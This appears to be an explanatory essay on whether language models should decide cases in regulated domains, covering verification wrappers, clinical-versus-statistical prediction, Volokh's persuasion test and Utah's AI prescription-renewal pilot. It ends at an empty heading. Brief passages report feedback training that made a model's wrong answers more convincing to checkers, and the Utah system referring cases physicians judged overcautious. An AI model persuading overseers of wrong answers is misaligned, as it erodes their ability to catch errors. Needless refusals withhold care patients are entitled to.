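# Should language models decide cases in regulated domains? The arguments for and against

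## What a verdict is and how a language model gives one

Courts, insurers, banks, tax authorities and benefit offices settle individual cases under rules that somebody else wrote. A judge may refuse an injunction, a bank may turn down a loan, or a benefit office may stop a payment. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read the papers in such a case and write an answer with reasons. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe a growing number of organisations that let such models act on material under explicit rules. Some people would let the model decide, at least in routine matters, and others would not let it decide at all. A third proposal is to have the model read the papers while a conventional program applies the rules. The disagreement is partly about how well the models perform, but also about what kind of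 act a decision is and what a language model does to produce one.

### Verdicts and regulated domains

A verdict is a decision that settles a particular case under a rule and takes effect for someone. Examples include the denial of an insurance claim, the approval of a loan, and the judgment of a court. A verdict on an insurance claim, for instance, determines whether the insurer owes the money.

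Predictions, recommendations and drafts can look much like verdicts on the page. A prediction states what is probably true or will probably happen, and it changes nobody's position. A prediction that an insurer will deny a claim is correct if the insurer denies it, even if the rules required payment. A recommendation advises someone who remains free to decide otherwise. A draft has the full wording of a verdict but no effect until someone with the authority adopts it. The sentence "Claim denied: no record of earlier treatment" could be a verdict or any of these, depending on what the organisation does with it next. If software sends it to the claimant, it is a verdict. If a claims officer must approve it first, it is a draft, although the difference is only formal if the officer approves every letter without reading it.

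*Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making* (Bechmann and Albrechtsen, 2026) describes drug manufacturing as moving from decision support, where a competent employee uses a language model's output, towards automated decision-making in tasks such as reviewing batch records and handling complaints.

A domain is regulated when outside rules fix who may decide, on what grounds, and how the person affected can challenge the result. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, points out that a regulated firm cannot choose its obligations or reword the awkward ones, and that compliance attaches to each action separately. A broker answering a complaint must show that the particular recommendation, on that particular account, satisfied the rule, even if its system gives suitable advice on the whole. Rhodes also cites a count of over a million binding restrictions in the United States Code of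 Federal Regulations, of which a single firm may face thousands.

Besides imposed rules, a regulated domain has a named decider, a duty to give reasons and a route of appeal, none of which applies when a streaming service picks films for its customers. The law or a contract gives the decision to a particular court, office or company, so a correct answer from anybody else binds no one (how far the law lets a machine fill the role varies). The decider must state the grounds for the decision, which tells the losing party what to contest. An appeal puts the case before somebody else, who needs to know which facts the decider accepted and which rule was applied to them.

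### An invented case: the spinal scan

Suppose an insurer covers a spinal scan on three conditions: the pain has lasted more than six weeks, the patient has tried other treatment, and the scan is medically necessary. A patient's back pain began on 3 March, and on 28 April a doctor asks the insurer to pay for a scan. The file contains a March note referring the patient to physiotherapy and an April letter mentioning home exercises with little relief, but nothing from a physiotherapist.

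*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) assigns each condition one of three states (satisfied, not satisfied or unknown) and uses an explicit function A to turn the list of states C(x) for a case x into the decision, D(x) = A(C(x)). The insurer's function approves the scan if all the conditions hold, denies it if any one of them fails, and otherwise returns a request for more information. If the pain had lasted only five weeks, the insurer would deny the scan regardless of what else was in the file.

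Checking the six-week condition takes only arithmetic. There are 56 days between 3 March and 28 April, more than the 42 in six weeks, so the condition is met. The treatment condition requires interpreting the file. A referral does not show that the patient went, and somebody has to decide whether exercises at home count as treatment. Searching for the word "physiotherapy" cannot settle this, because the word would appear both in this file and in one recording that the patient had refused it. To decide medical necessity, even a reader who knows every fact in the file must weigh what the scan could change against the chance that the pain will pass by itself.

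The two ends of this range correspond to what legal theory calls rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when the law receives its content. A rule's content is settled before anyone acts, while a standard's is settled afterwards, when somebody judges what was done. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the 65-mile-an-hour speed limit as an example of a rule, since a driver who goes faster has broken the law whatever the circumstances. "More than six weeks" is a rule and "medically necessary" is a standard. The insurer could replace the standard with a rule by publishing a list of diagnoses that qualify for a scan, but any such list would allow some pointless scans and exclude some patients who need one. Kaplow discusses this problem as over- and underinclusiveness. Precision is a separate matter, as Kaplow (2012) explains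 in *General Characteristics of Rules*, because a command can draw fine or coarse distinctions whether it draws them in advance or in the course of a ruling.

For automating decisions, the more useful distinction is between checkable conditions and judgment conditions. A fixed procedure can settle a checkable condition from stated facts without interpretation, while a judgment condition requires interpretation, weighing or a value judgment. In Rhodes's examples from compliance work, a few lines of code can settle whether a firm keeps its logs for twenty-four months, but code cannot settle whether a disclosure is "adequate". The distinction does not depend on difficulty, since a checkable condition can be tedious to check and the answer to a judgment condition can be obvious to anyone who reads the file.

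The phrase "from stated facts" matters in that definition because whether a condition is checkable depends on which facts the file states. If the file had a field reading "physiotherapy sessions attended: 6", and the policy required at least four, the treatment condition would be as checkable as the date. But the file holds prose, so someone or something must first turn the prose into a stated fact.

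Mistaking one type of condition for the other causes problems in both directions. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code that tries to decide what is "material" will pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and so certify something nobody assessed. Using a language model to check the three-day deadline spends money and time on comparing two dates. The first mistake is more serious, and the insurer could easily make it with a program that approves every scan whose doctor's letter contains the words "medically necessary". The two types are also not always easy to tell apart. When Rhodes had four language models sort conditions taken from actual regulation, they often disagreed about which ones a fixed check could settle.

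### From text to a decision

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce a whole decision letter. The probabilities come from training, which starts with predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, and finally on pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better.

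How the program picks the word makes a difference to the patient. Suppose the letter has reached the point where the next word is "approved" or "denied", and ignore all other words. The model computes a score for each, a and d, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(approved) = exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + exp(d/τ))

The operator usually controls the number τ, called the temperature. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2 and a temperature of 1, "approved" has a probability of 0.73. Programs commonly choose the word at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. About one run in four then ends in a denial for the same patient. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of approval rises to 0.88, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. Even at zero, identical requests to a shared server can return different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM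 Inference*, a 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to the number of other requests the server is handling at the same time. That number affects the order in which the server adds values, and therefore how the results are rounded.

Each word also depends on all the words before it, including those the model has written. The reasons in a letter can therefore influence whether the model writes "approved" or "denied" only if they come first. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) measured the effects of this order and of the rule's language by having six models judge Korean support conversations. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models from different companies scored 0.55 with the rule in Korean and 0.71 with it in English. When the models wrote a rationale before the verdict, the figures rose to 0.64 and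 0.78.

A language model can also give a verdict without writing anything. In the simplest version, which Jurafsky and Martin show, a program gives the model a sentence that stops just before the answer and compares the probabilities of two words that could complete it. For the scan, the text would end "The claim is", and the program would compare the probabilities of "approved" and "denied". Models built for this purpose reached the market in September 2026, when the company TypeSafe released Jev. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes the interface. The user supplies a text and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of options, and receives a probability for every option and no prose. TypeSafe denies that Jev is a large language model and has not published its architecture, but most of the open models that copy the interface run on ordinary language models.

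Lawyers and legal offices have already found uses for such models. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, uses them to choose which of several court holdings, if any, is the right authority for a point. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, built one for a public legal office that must send each incoming court communication to the right unit. They want its probabilities to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of answers with a stated probability of 0.8 are right. They also include a "none of these" option, so that the model can abstain and the case can go to a person.

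A probability for each option provides more than a valid output format. Software can force a text-writing model to produce one of two permitted words, but Rafe and Das (2026) observe in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* that the valid format does not make the probability behind the word meaningful. Tang and Zheng add that a model's option probabilities can disagree with the answer it would write, so the choice between using the probabilities and using the written answer can change the outcome for the patient.

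Wording also affects these models. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) swapped the definitions attached to the options "yes" and "no". A model that followed the definitions would have changed its label and kept its decision. One open model flipped 76.9% of its decisions, compared with 6.5% when the options were named 0 and 1. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that endorsements of an option were the most consistent outside influence on three such models.

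Both methods are statistical, and randomness is only a small part of what makes them so. An operator can turn off the random draw, and option-probability models never use one (though Jev still changed 4 of 510 labels on an identical repeat, in one evaluation that Tang and Zheng review). Even without the draw, the answer is computed from a very large set of numbers fitted to examples, and it reflects what has tended to go with similar case papers. The insurer's rule is more text alongside the doctor's letter, and nothing in the mechanism forces the output to follow it. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) deleted the governing rule from compliance cases and found that the verdicts of five older open models changed only about 5% of the time. They attribute much of this to easy cases, whose facts point to the answer without the rule. The result is therefore weaker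 evidence that models neglect the rule than it first appears, but it does show that a correct verdict need not have come from the rule.

A rule engine, by contrast, is a program that applies written rules to stated facts and always gives the same result for the same facts. It determines that 56 is greater than 42 without assigning a probability. It can still be wrong. If the programmer wrote 24 instead of 42, it will make the same error for every patient whose pain duration falls between those two numbers.

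### A model with a wrapper, or a model that only reads

Handschuh and colleagues distinguish two ways to combine a language model with a set of rules. The designer can put the rules in the model's instructions and have the model apply them, or keep the rules executable and give the model the work that rules cannot do.

In the first design, the language model produces the verdict. Few people propose to release it untested, so the designer adds a verification wrapper, a layer around the model that tests the verdict before it takes effect. Suppose the model has denied the scan because the pain lasted "under six weeks". A formal check recomputes the interval from the dates, finds a mismatch, and rejects the letter. A second model, given the file and the letter, might flag the same mismatch. A confidence threshold uses only the verdict's probability. In what Rafe and Das call a decision gate,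 a program accepts the top option if its probability reaches a set level and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or a person. With a threshold of 0.9, an approval at 0.73 would go to a claims officer. The wrapper may also be a person who reads and signs every letter.

Designers can combine these tests. Bechmann and Albrechtsen do so for drug manufacturing, and advise using a second model only as a supplement because two language models can have the same weaknesses. Handschuh and colleagues describe a version called "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", in which rules accept the model's proposal, narrow it, or refuse it with a reason. If a proposal is refused, the model then generates another. They concede that this limits what can happen but doesn't show whether an accepted proposal is the best one. A denial of the scan could pass every check on the list, including the date check, and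 still be wrong about whether the scan is necessary.

In the second design the model only reads the file and reports facts, and a rule engine computes the verdict. Handschuh and colleagues call the reading part "Model as Sensor". For each pending document, a rule prompts the model for particular statements, each with a verbatim quotation. A separate program checks that the quotation occurs in the document. An acceptance rule then admits the statement as a fact or rejects it with a reason, and the engine uses only admitted facts. In the scan case, the model would report the date the pain began and quote the sentence that gives it, and the engine would do the subtraction.

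The model can still make errors when it reads the record. Suppose it reports "physiotherapy" as a treatment the patient has tried and quotes the March referral as evidence. The report is false even though the quotation is genuine, because the patient was only referred for physiotherapy. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible but wrong value can pass every measurable check, and that a second reader, either a person or a cross-check, is needed to catch it.

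The rules can also take uncertain facts. Antunes and colleagues compute the urgency of a court communication with a written rubric in code, which takes the model's probabilities for facts such as whether a court has granted an injunction. For the scan, if the dates are certain, the treatment condition has a probability of 0.9 and necessity has a probability of 0.7, the probability of approval is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, provided the two readings are independent. An officer can see from the separate probabilities which condition lowers the figure most, which they couldn't do if the model had only given 0.63 for the whole claim.

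Medical necessity blurs the boundary between the designs. No rule engine can compute it from the file, so the insurer needs another way to determine it. It could ask a doctor, which keeps the judgment with a person but gives up some of the automation. It could write a list of qualifying diagnoses, but that would apply a different policy from the one it sold. Or it could ask the language model and treat the reply as one more fact. *SCOPE* (2026) uses the third approach when it turns written policies into programs. Code extracts values and combines the results, while each condition that calls for subjective judgment goes to a language-model classifier with a self-contained instruction. If the dates and treatment meet the policy's terms, the classifier's reply on necessity decides the claim, and the rule engine only passes it on.

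## The case for letting language models decide

People who favour letting language models decide cases usually argue that a model should be compared with the officer or judge who decides them now, since no perfect decider exists. These officials often get cases wrong and often treat similar cases differently. If a model would do better on some class of cases, at a cost the organisation can afford, then not using it harms the people whose cases are wrongly decided as a result.

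In a hypothetical example, an insurer's officers wrongly decide 120 of every 1,000 scan requests, and a model would wrongly decide 80. Keeping the officers would then mean 40 more wrong decisions per thousand. This comparison assumes that someone can tell which decisions were wrong and that the two sets of mistakes are equally bad. A model that wrongly denied 80 scans could do more harm than officers whose 120 mistakes were mostly approvals of unnecessary scans. Most of the dispute, though, is about whether a model would make fewer mistakes, and here the case for models relies on seventy years of research into a related question.

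### Statistical against expert prediction

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1954) asked whether clinicians predict better than formulas. He gathered about twenty studies, on outcomes such as success in training, reoffending on parole and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Meehl also gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. A formula may predict from a professor's habits that the professor will go to the cinema tonight, but nobody should believe that prediction after hearing that the professor has just broken a leg.

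Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even a crude formula can predict better than people do. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past outcomes, but Dawes put the variables on a common scale and weighted them equally. In one example, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave them (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. Only admitted students had later ratings, which probably makes the committee look worse than it was, because it had already used its judgment to remove the weakest applicants. Dawes concluded that people are good at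 choosing which information to consider but bad at combining it.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The clinicians' experience made little difference. In many of the studies the two were about equally accurate, but a formula costs far less to use than an expert.

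*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges on bail decisions. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail, and under state law judges were to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk, using arrests from 2008 to 2013, about 758,000 of which had led to such a decision. Nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have returned to court, but courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. The researchers therefore took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until it was as strict as the stricter judges. For each extra person jailed, the algorithm would have prevented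 more missed court dates than the stricter judges did.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated the whole city, using similar defendants whom judges had released to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. In the simulation, the algorithm reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. They warn that a judge may care about other things, such as whether the defendant would lose a job, and an algorithm looks good partly because the comparison measures only the outcome it was built to predict.

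A statistical tool is not automatically better, either. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites later research on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. COMPAS did no better than a model with two variables or the pooled guesses of people without legal training.

How far these findings apply to language models depends on the kind of verdict. Every tool in these studies predicted something researchers could later measure, such as whether a defendant returned to court. No later event shows whether a scan was medically necessary in April, because even if the pain passes by itself in May, the scan may have been the right decision given what the doctor knew. The insurer could score the model against its own doctors' verdicts, but by that measure the model could never do better than the doctors. Checkable conditions do have right answers,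 but a rule engine already gives those. The research therefore best supports using a model where a verdict depends on a forecast, such as whether a borrower will repay. Even there, the formulas in these studies were built to predict a particular outcome, whereas a general language model learned mainly to continue text.

### Noise among human deciders

Disagreement between human deciders reveals errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If two officers reach opposite verdicts on the same file, at least one of them is wrong. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) is named for this kind of unwanted variation and describes an insurance company that gave the same cases to several of its underwriters, who set premiums. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters, who value claims.

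Courts show the same pattern. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared American immigration judges' decisions on asylum claims. In the Miami court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

The argument for a model is that one decider applied to every file removes the differences between deciders. The objection is that it may replace them with a shared mistake. Statisticians split the average squared error into two parts:

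mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Suppose adjusters value claims correctly on average, with a spread of $200, while a model values every claim $150 too low. The adjusters' mean squared error is 200² = 40,000 and the model's is 150² = 22,500, so the model is more accurate by this measure. But it underpays every claimant, and the insurer keeps the difference. If an adjuster had undervalued a claim, a colleague's higher figure might have alerted somebody to the underpayment.

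Supporters can rightly answer that a uniform error is easier to correct once found, but somebody has to look for it. The model must also be consistent, and one that picks its words at random may not be.

### Access and delay

Waiting for a decision also harms people, and comparing error rates doesn't account for that harm. Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, made this argument to the state of Utah in a proposal attached to the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of their area. A patient whose prescription runs out may have to wait for an appointment or travel a long way, and some stop taking the medicine. The proposal cites estimates that such lapses cost between $100 billion and $300 billion a year in direct health care expenses across the United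 States. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, also lists provider shortages and cost as barriers to renewal.

Letting more people decide cases would also shorten the queue. Utah had already extended prescribing powers to pharmacists, nurse practitioners and others, though Doctronic says problems remain. A more serious objection is that speed helps only the people who get the right answer. If an insurer wrongly denies a scan in seconds and the appeal takes months, the patient still waits. Delay is therefore a much stronger argument for letting a model approve requests than for letting it refuse them.

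### Volokh's test of persuasion

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a way to assess an AI judge without first knowing the right decision in each case. Volokh argues that programs should be assessed by their results. If a program reliably diagnosed illnesses, patients would have good reason to use it however it worked. Judges produce decisions with written opinions, and lawyers assess them largely by whether those opinions persuade. In Volokh's test, a program and some human judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel compares them without knowing who wrote which. This is a version of what Volokh calls the John Henry test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as well as those of an ordinary competent judge, Volokh argues, we should be willing to accept it as a judge.

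Volokh expected programs to do lesser jobs, such as interpreting in court and drafting for judges, before deciding cases. His 2019 argument assumed a capable program. Posner and Saran have since asked language models to decide an appeal that federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment.

Persuading a panel is not the same as being right, however. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made a model's incorrect answers more convincing to the people checking them. A test of persuasiveness would reward exactly that. Volokh can reply that human judges and advocates also learn to persuade, and that a panel with both sides' briefs can catch a false citation or a misread record. But in a close case a skilled writer can produce a good opinion for either party. A model that could do so would pass Volokh's test whichever way it decided,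 and the panel would have learned how well it writes without learning whether to trust its choice of winner. (The duty to give reasons raises a further problem, about whether the written reasons produced the verdict.)

### The open-box fallacy and six conditions for approval

Konrad and colleagues focus on the institutions around a model rather than the model's merits. They accept that research into a model's internal workings gives useful evidence, but they call it the open-box fallacy to make that evidence the test of whether anyone may use the model. Societies license surgeons without a theory of their cognition, relying instead on training, examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability, and a procedure for withdrawing the licence. They argue that requiring an explanation of a model's mechanism before any use would be a different standard from the one people face,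 not a stricter version of it.

Inspecting a model's internal workings might not help much anyway. In a clinical study, Basu and colleagues found a gap of 53 percentage points between the detection of hazards in a model's internal representations and in its output, so its answers often did not reflect information the model contained.

Supporters want models approved for specific uses, because a model's ability can differ sharply between tasks that look alike. Their main evidence is a field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. AI improved the consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. By this reasoning, an insurer's success with a model that drafts letters does not justify letting the model decide claims.

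Each proposed use must then meet six conditions, which Konrad and colleagues together call Verification Coverage.

| Condition | Problem it answers | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Ability varies between nearby tasks | Share of real queries that fall within the approved scope |
| Verifier strength | The developer's own evidence may be incomplete or self-serving | A check for each output, and data on how well evaluators cope as models improve |
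| Monitoring maturity | Performance can change after release | A statistically valid surveillance plan |
| Accountability clarity | Somebody must answer for harm | A named responsible party |
| Contestability | Affected people notice errors that evaluators miss | A route of appeal with recorded response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | New evidence should change the approval | Thresholds set in advance, a named decision-maker and a measured time to act |

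An evaluator scores each condition 1 if it is present and properly documented and 0 if not. For a deployment d, the overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

VC(d) = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A use that meets five of the six conditions would average 0.83, but its lowest score is 0, so it gets no approval. High accuracy cannot make up for the lack of an appeal. A result of 1 only makes the use eligible, and an institution must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

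The rule is strict, even though it is part of the case for letting models decide. Konrad and colleagues rate existing arrangements for AI in several fields as high, medium or low on each of the six conditions. Medicine rates low on monitoring, partly because a review of 692 approved AI devices found that the documents for only 62 included a prospective study for surveillance after release. Credit also rates low on monitoring, although applicants can get reasons and corrections. Criminal justice rates low on four of the six conditions.

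The comparison with surgeons is weakest on exams. A surgeon's exam tests only a few skills, but a hospital can infer the rest because human skills tend to go together. Konrad and colleagues' own evidence of uneven ability suggests that this inference is much less safe for a model. Narrowing the approved use deals with differences between tasks, but a model's ability may also vary between patients' files within the same task. Monitoring would have to detect that variation, which requires some way to recognise a wrong verdict.

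Konrad and colleagues count institutional checks such as review and appeal as verification for decisions about credit, welfare or liberty. Where a field has no plausible check, they would withhold approval and let the model do no more than support a named person. So whether a model may decide medical necessity under their scheme depends on whether an appeal to another fallible judge is a good enough check.

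### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has used a similar staged approval. In October 2025 the state made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose prescription-renewal service opened in January 2026. A patient proves their identity online and photographs the medicine's label. The system checks the prescription against records from Surescripts, a prescription network, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It then judges whether clinical guidelines support a renewal. The agreement listed 192 drugs that the system could renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

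Utah's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce certain rules, including those on unlicensed practice, while the company keeps to the agreement's terms. The state did not license the chatbot. The company must report monthly, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

The original plan had three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviewed each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system would send the renewal and a physician would review it afterwards. After that, physicians would review a sample of 5% to 10% each month. The system therefore only drafts renewals in the first phase but decides them from the second phase on. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can leave the first phase,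 and the office must still approve the move. The state has also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. In a later phase, the renewals for which the physician wanted more information, about 6.5% of all requests (9% of 72%), would have reached the pharmacy without it.

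*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that physician reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is the fair comparison, and the result is encouraging, but the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician and the AI could agree on the same wrong answer. Agreement with physicians also cannot show that the AI does better than they do.

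The best objection to the pilot came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed on 20 April. They wrote that every refill requires a clinical reassessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live, and they asked the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. This was a good answer for the first phase, but the pilot is meant to test whether physicians can stop reviewing every renewal.

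Doctronic replies more directly in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) takes a similar approach to whether the system should need access to a patient's health records, by considering what information people who renew prescriptions routinely have. The board compares the system with what a physician should do, while the company compares it with common practice. If the usual renewal is careless, matching it is a weak argument for approving the system, but the argument for requiring a physician is also weak.

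Measured against Konrad and colleagues' conditions, the pilot is narrow in scope and lets patients ask for a physician at any point, but it is less clear who is responsible. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and injured patients keep their right to sue. But the agreement protects physicians from certain professional discipline if they only lend their names to the system's renewals and have no direct contact with patients. The state's FAQ nevertheless says that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, found the contract murky about the company's accountability for injuries.

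Doctronic's proposal also lists the rates to measure but sets no pass mark for them. For newer pilots in which an AI diagnoses and treats a few conditions, the state requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed safety stops before review can take place after the prescription is issued instead of before. If the two measures are comparable, Doctronic's 91% would fall short.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, so the argument from access still rested on a forecast. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that physicians were still reviewing every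 renewal and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The agreement's original term ran to October 2026, and the state can choose to grant up to two 12-month extensions. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported on 6 October that Utah had approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

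## The case against verdicts from statistical models

Utah is testing its system mainly by how often physicians agree with it. Many opponents of automated verdicts think no rate of agreement could justify them. They object to how a statistical model reaches a verdict, or to the absence of a person behind it, and would do so even if the model made fewer errors than people do. Of their at least five separate arguments, some could be answered by building better models, but others would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

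### Evidence about other people

Suppose a bus injures somebody, and an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. Now suppose nobody saw the bus, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, point out that courts readily accept the witness but usually refuse to hold the company liable based on its market share, although the chance of a mistake is the same. In a criminal version, ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nothing shows which one held back. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people would not convict any of them on that figure alone.

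The argument against statistical models generalises this reluctance. On this argument, a verdict must rest on evidence about the person it binds. A statistical model draws inferences about that person from data about others, so even an accurate output cannot support a verdict. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, sets out this argument in order to reject it, and extends it to language models because they also work by matching patterns in their training data.

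Whether the argument applies to a model that reads an individual file depends on what is wrong with using market share as evidence. *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) compares three answers. One, proposed by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in 1986, is that evidence must have an appropriate causal connection with the fact in dispute. The accident causes a witness to report a blue bus, but it does not cause the company's market share.

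Enoch and colleagues require sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. In their lottery example, someone whose ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know that it has lost, even after the draw. Someone who has looked up the numbers in a newspaper does know, even if misprints leave the same one-in-a-million chance of error, because the newspaper would most probably have shown a win if the ticket had won. A belief based on the market share fails this test because the share would have been 70% whichever company's bus was involved.

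Schmidt and colleagues prefer a third answer, Martin Smith's account of "normic support". Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. A mistake by the witness would need an explanation, such as bad light, but the bus belonging to another company would not, because 30% of buses do. They use this test to object to the COMPAS risk score that a court considered when it sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. They argue that software comparing DNA samples can sometimes pass the test.

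A risk score applies a fixed formula to a few facts about a defendant. A language model deciding on the spinal scan reads this patient's dates and a letter from this patient's doctor. Both are individual evidence by all three tests. If the pain had begun on 1 April instead of 3 March, the letter would most probably have given that date, and a competent model would have denied the scan. The model learned to read such letters from other texts, but a claims officer also learned from other people's files. Chiao similarly argues that a bail judge who considers an arrestee's demeanour, job and drug problem relies on generalisations about earlier arrestees, which, unlike the algorithm's, have not been tested.

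*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule (2022)* stresses that a judge can take into account an unexpected fact, such as a defendant having dependents. A language model can do this too, if someone has written the fact down.

The objection does apply where the file has no evidence on a condition, such as whether the patient went to physiotherapy. If the model treats that condition as met because patients with referrals usually go, its reasoning is no better than relying on the market share. The file and the verdict would have been the same if this patient had stayed at home. An officer could make the same assumption, and in both cases the right response is to ask for the missing record. Random sampling creates a similar problem, because a claim may be wrongly denied only because of the draw. The insurer can fix both problems by requiring evidence for each condition and turning off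 random sampling.

Even where the objection applies, it may not justify keeping the model out. Enoch and colleagues imagine choosing between two criminal court systems for one's children to live under, one that meets the higher standard of knowledge and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. They distrust statistics in court because of the incentives they create. If 98% of a stadium crowd has gatecrashed and courts convict on that figure, a spectator gains nothing by buying a ticket, because the courts will convict him anyway. The same reasoning counts against a model that fills gaps from the typical case. If the insurer assumes that patients attend physiotherapy, patients and their doctors have little reason to send in the records.

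Chiao adds that truth can matter across many cases as well as in one. Convicting everyone in the prison yard would produce one wrong verdict, while acquitting everyone would produce 99. This does not make conviction right, since punishing an innocent person may be far worse than freeing a guilty one, but it does show a drawback of refusing to rely on statistics. *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* (Ross) argues that such a refusal can be a serious injustice to an injured person who can prove which group of companies did the harm but not which company. *Legal Standards of Proof* (Silva, 2025) also defends exceptions, arguing that statistics alone sometimes give normic support.

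Insisting on individual proof can protect a biased decision-maker. Chiao discusses *McCleskey v. Kemp*, in which McCleskey, a man on death row in Georgia, offered statistics suggesting that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed black victims. In 1987 the US Supreme Court rejected his claim of discrimination by five votes to four, because the statistics did not show that any official had discriminated against him personally. A patient who suspected an insurer's model of bias would probably also have only statistics to offer.

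### Reasons that leave out the cause

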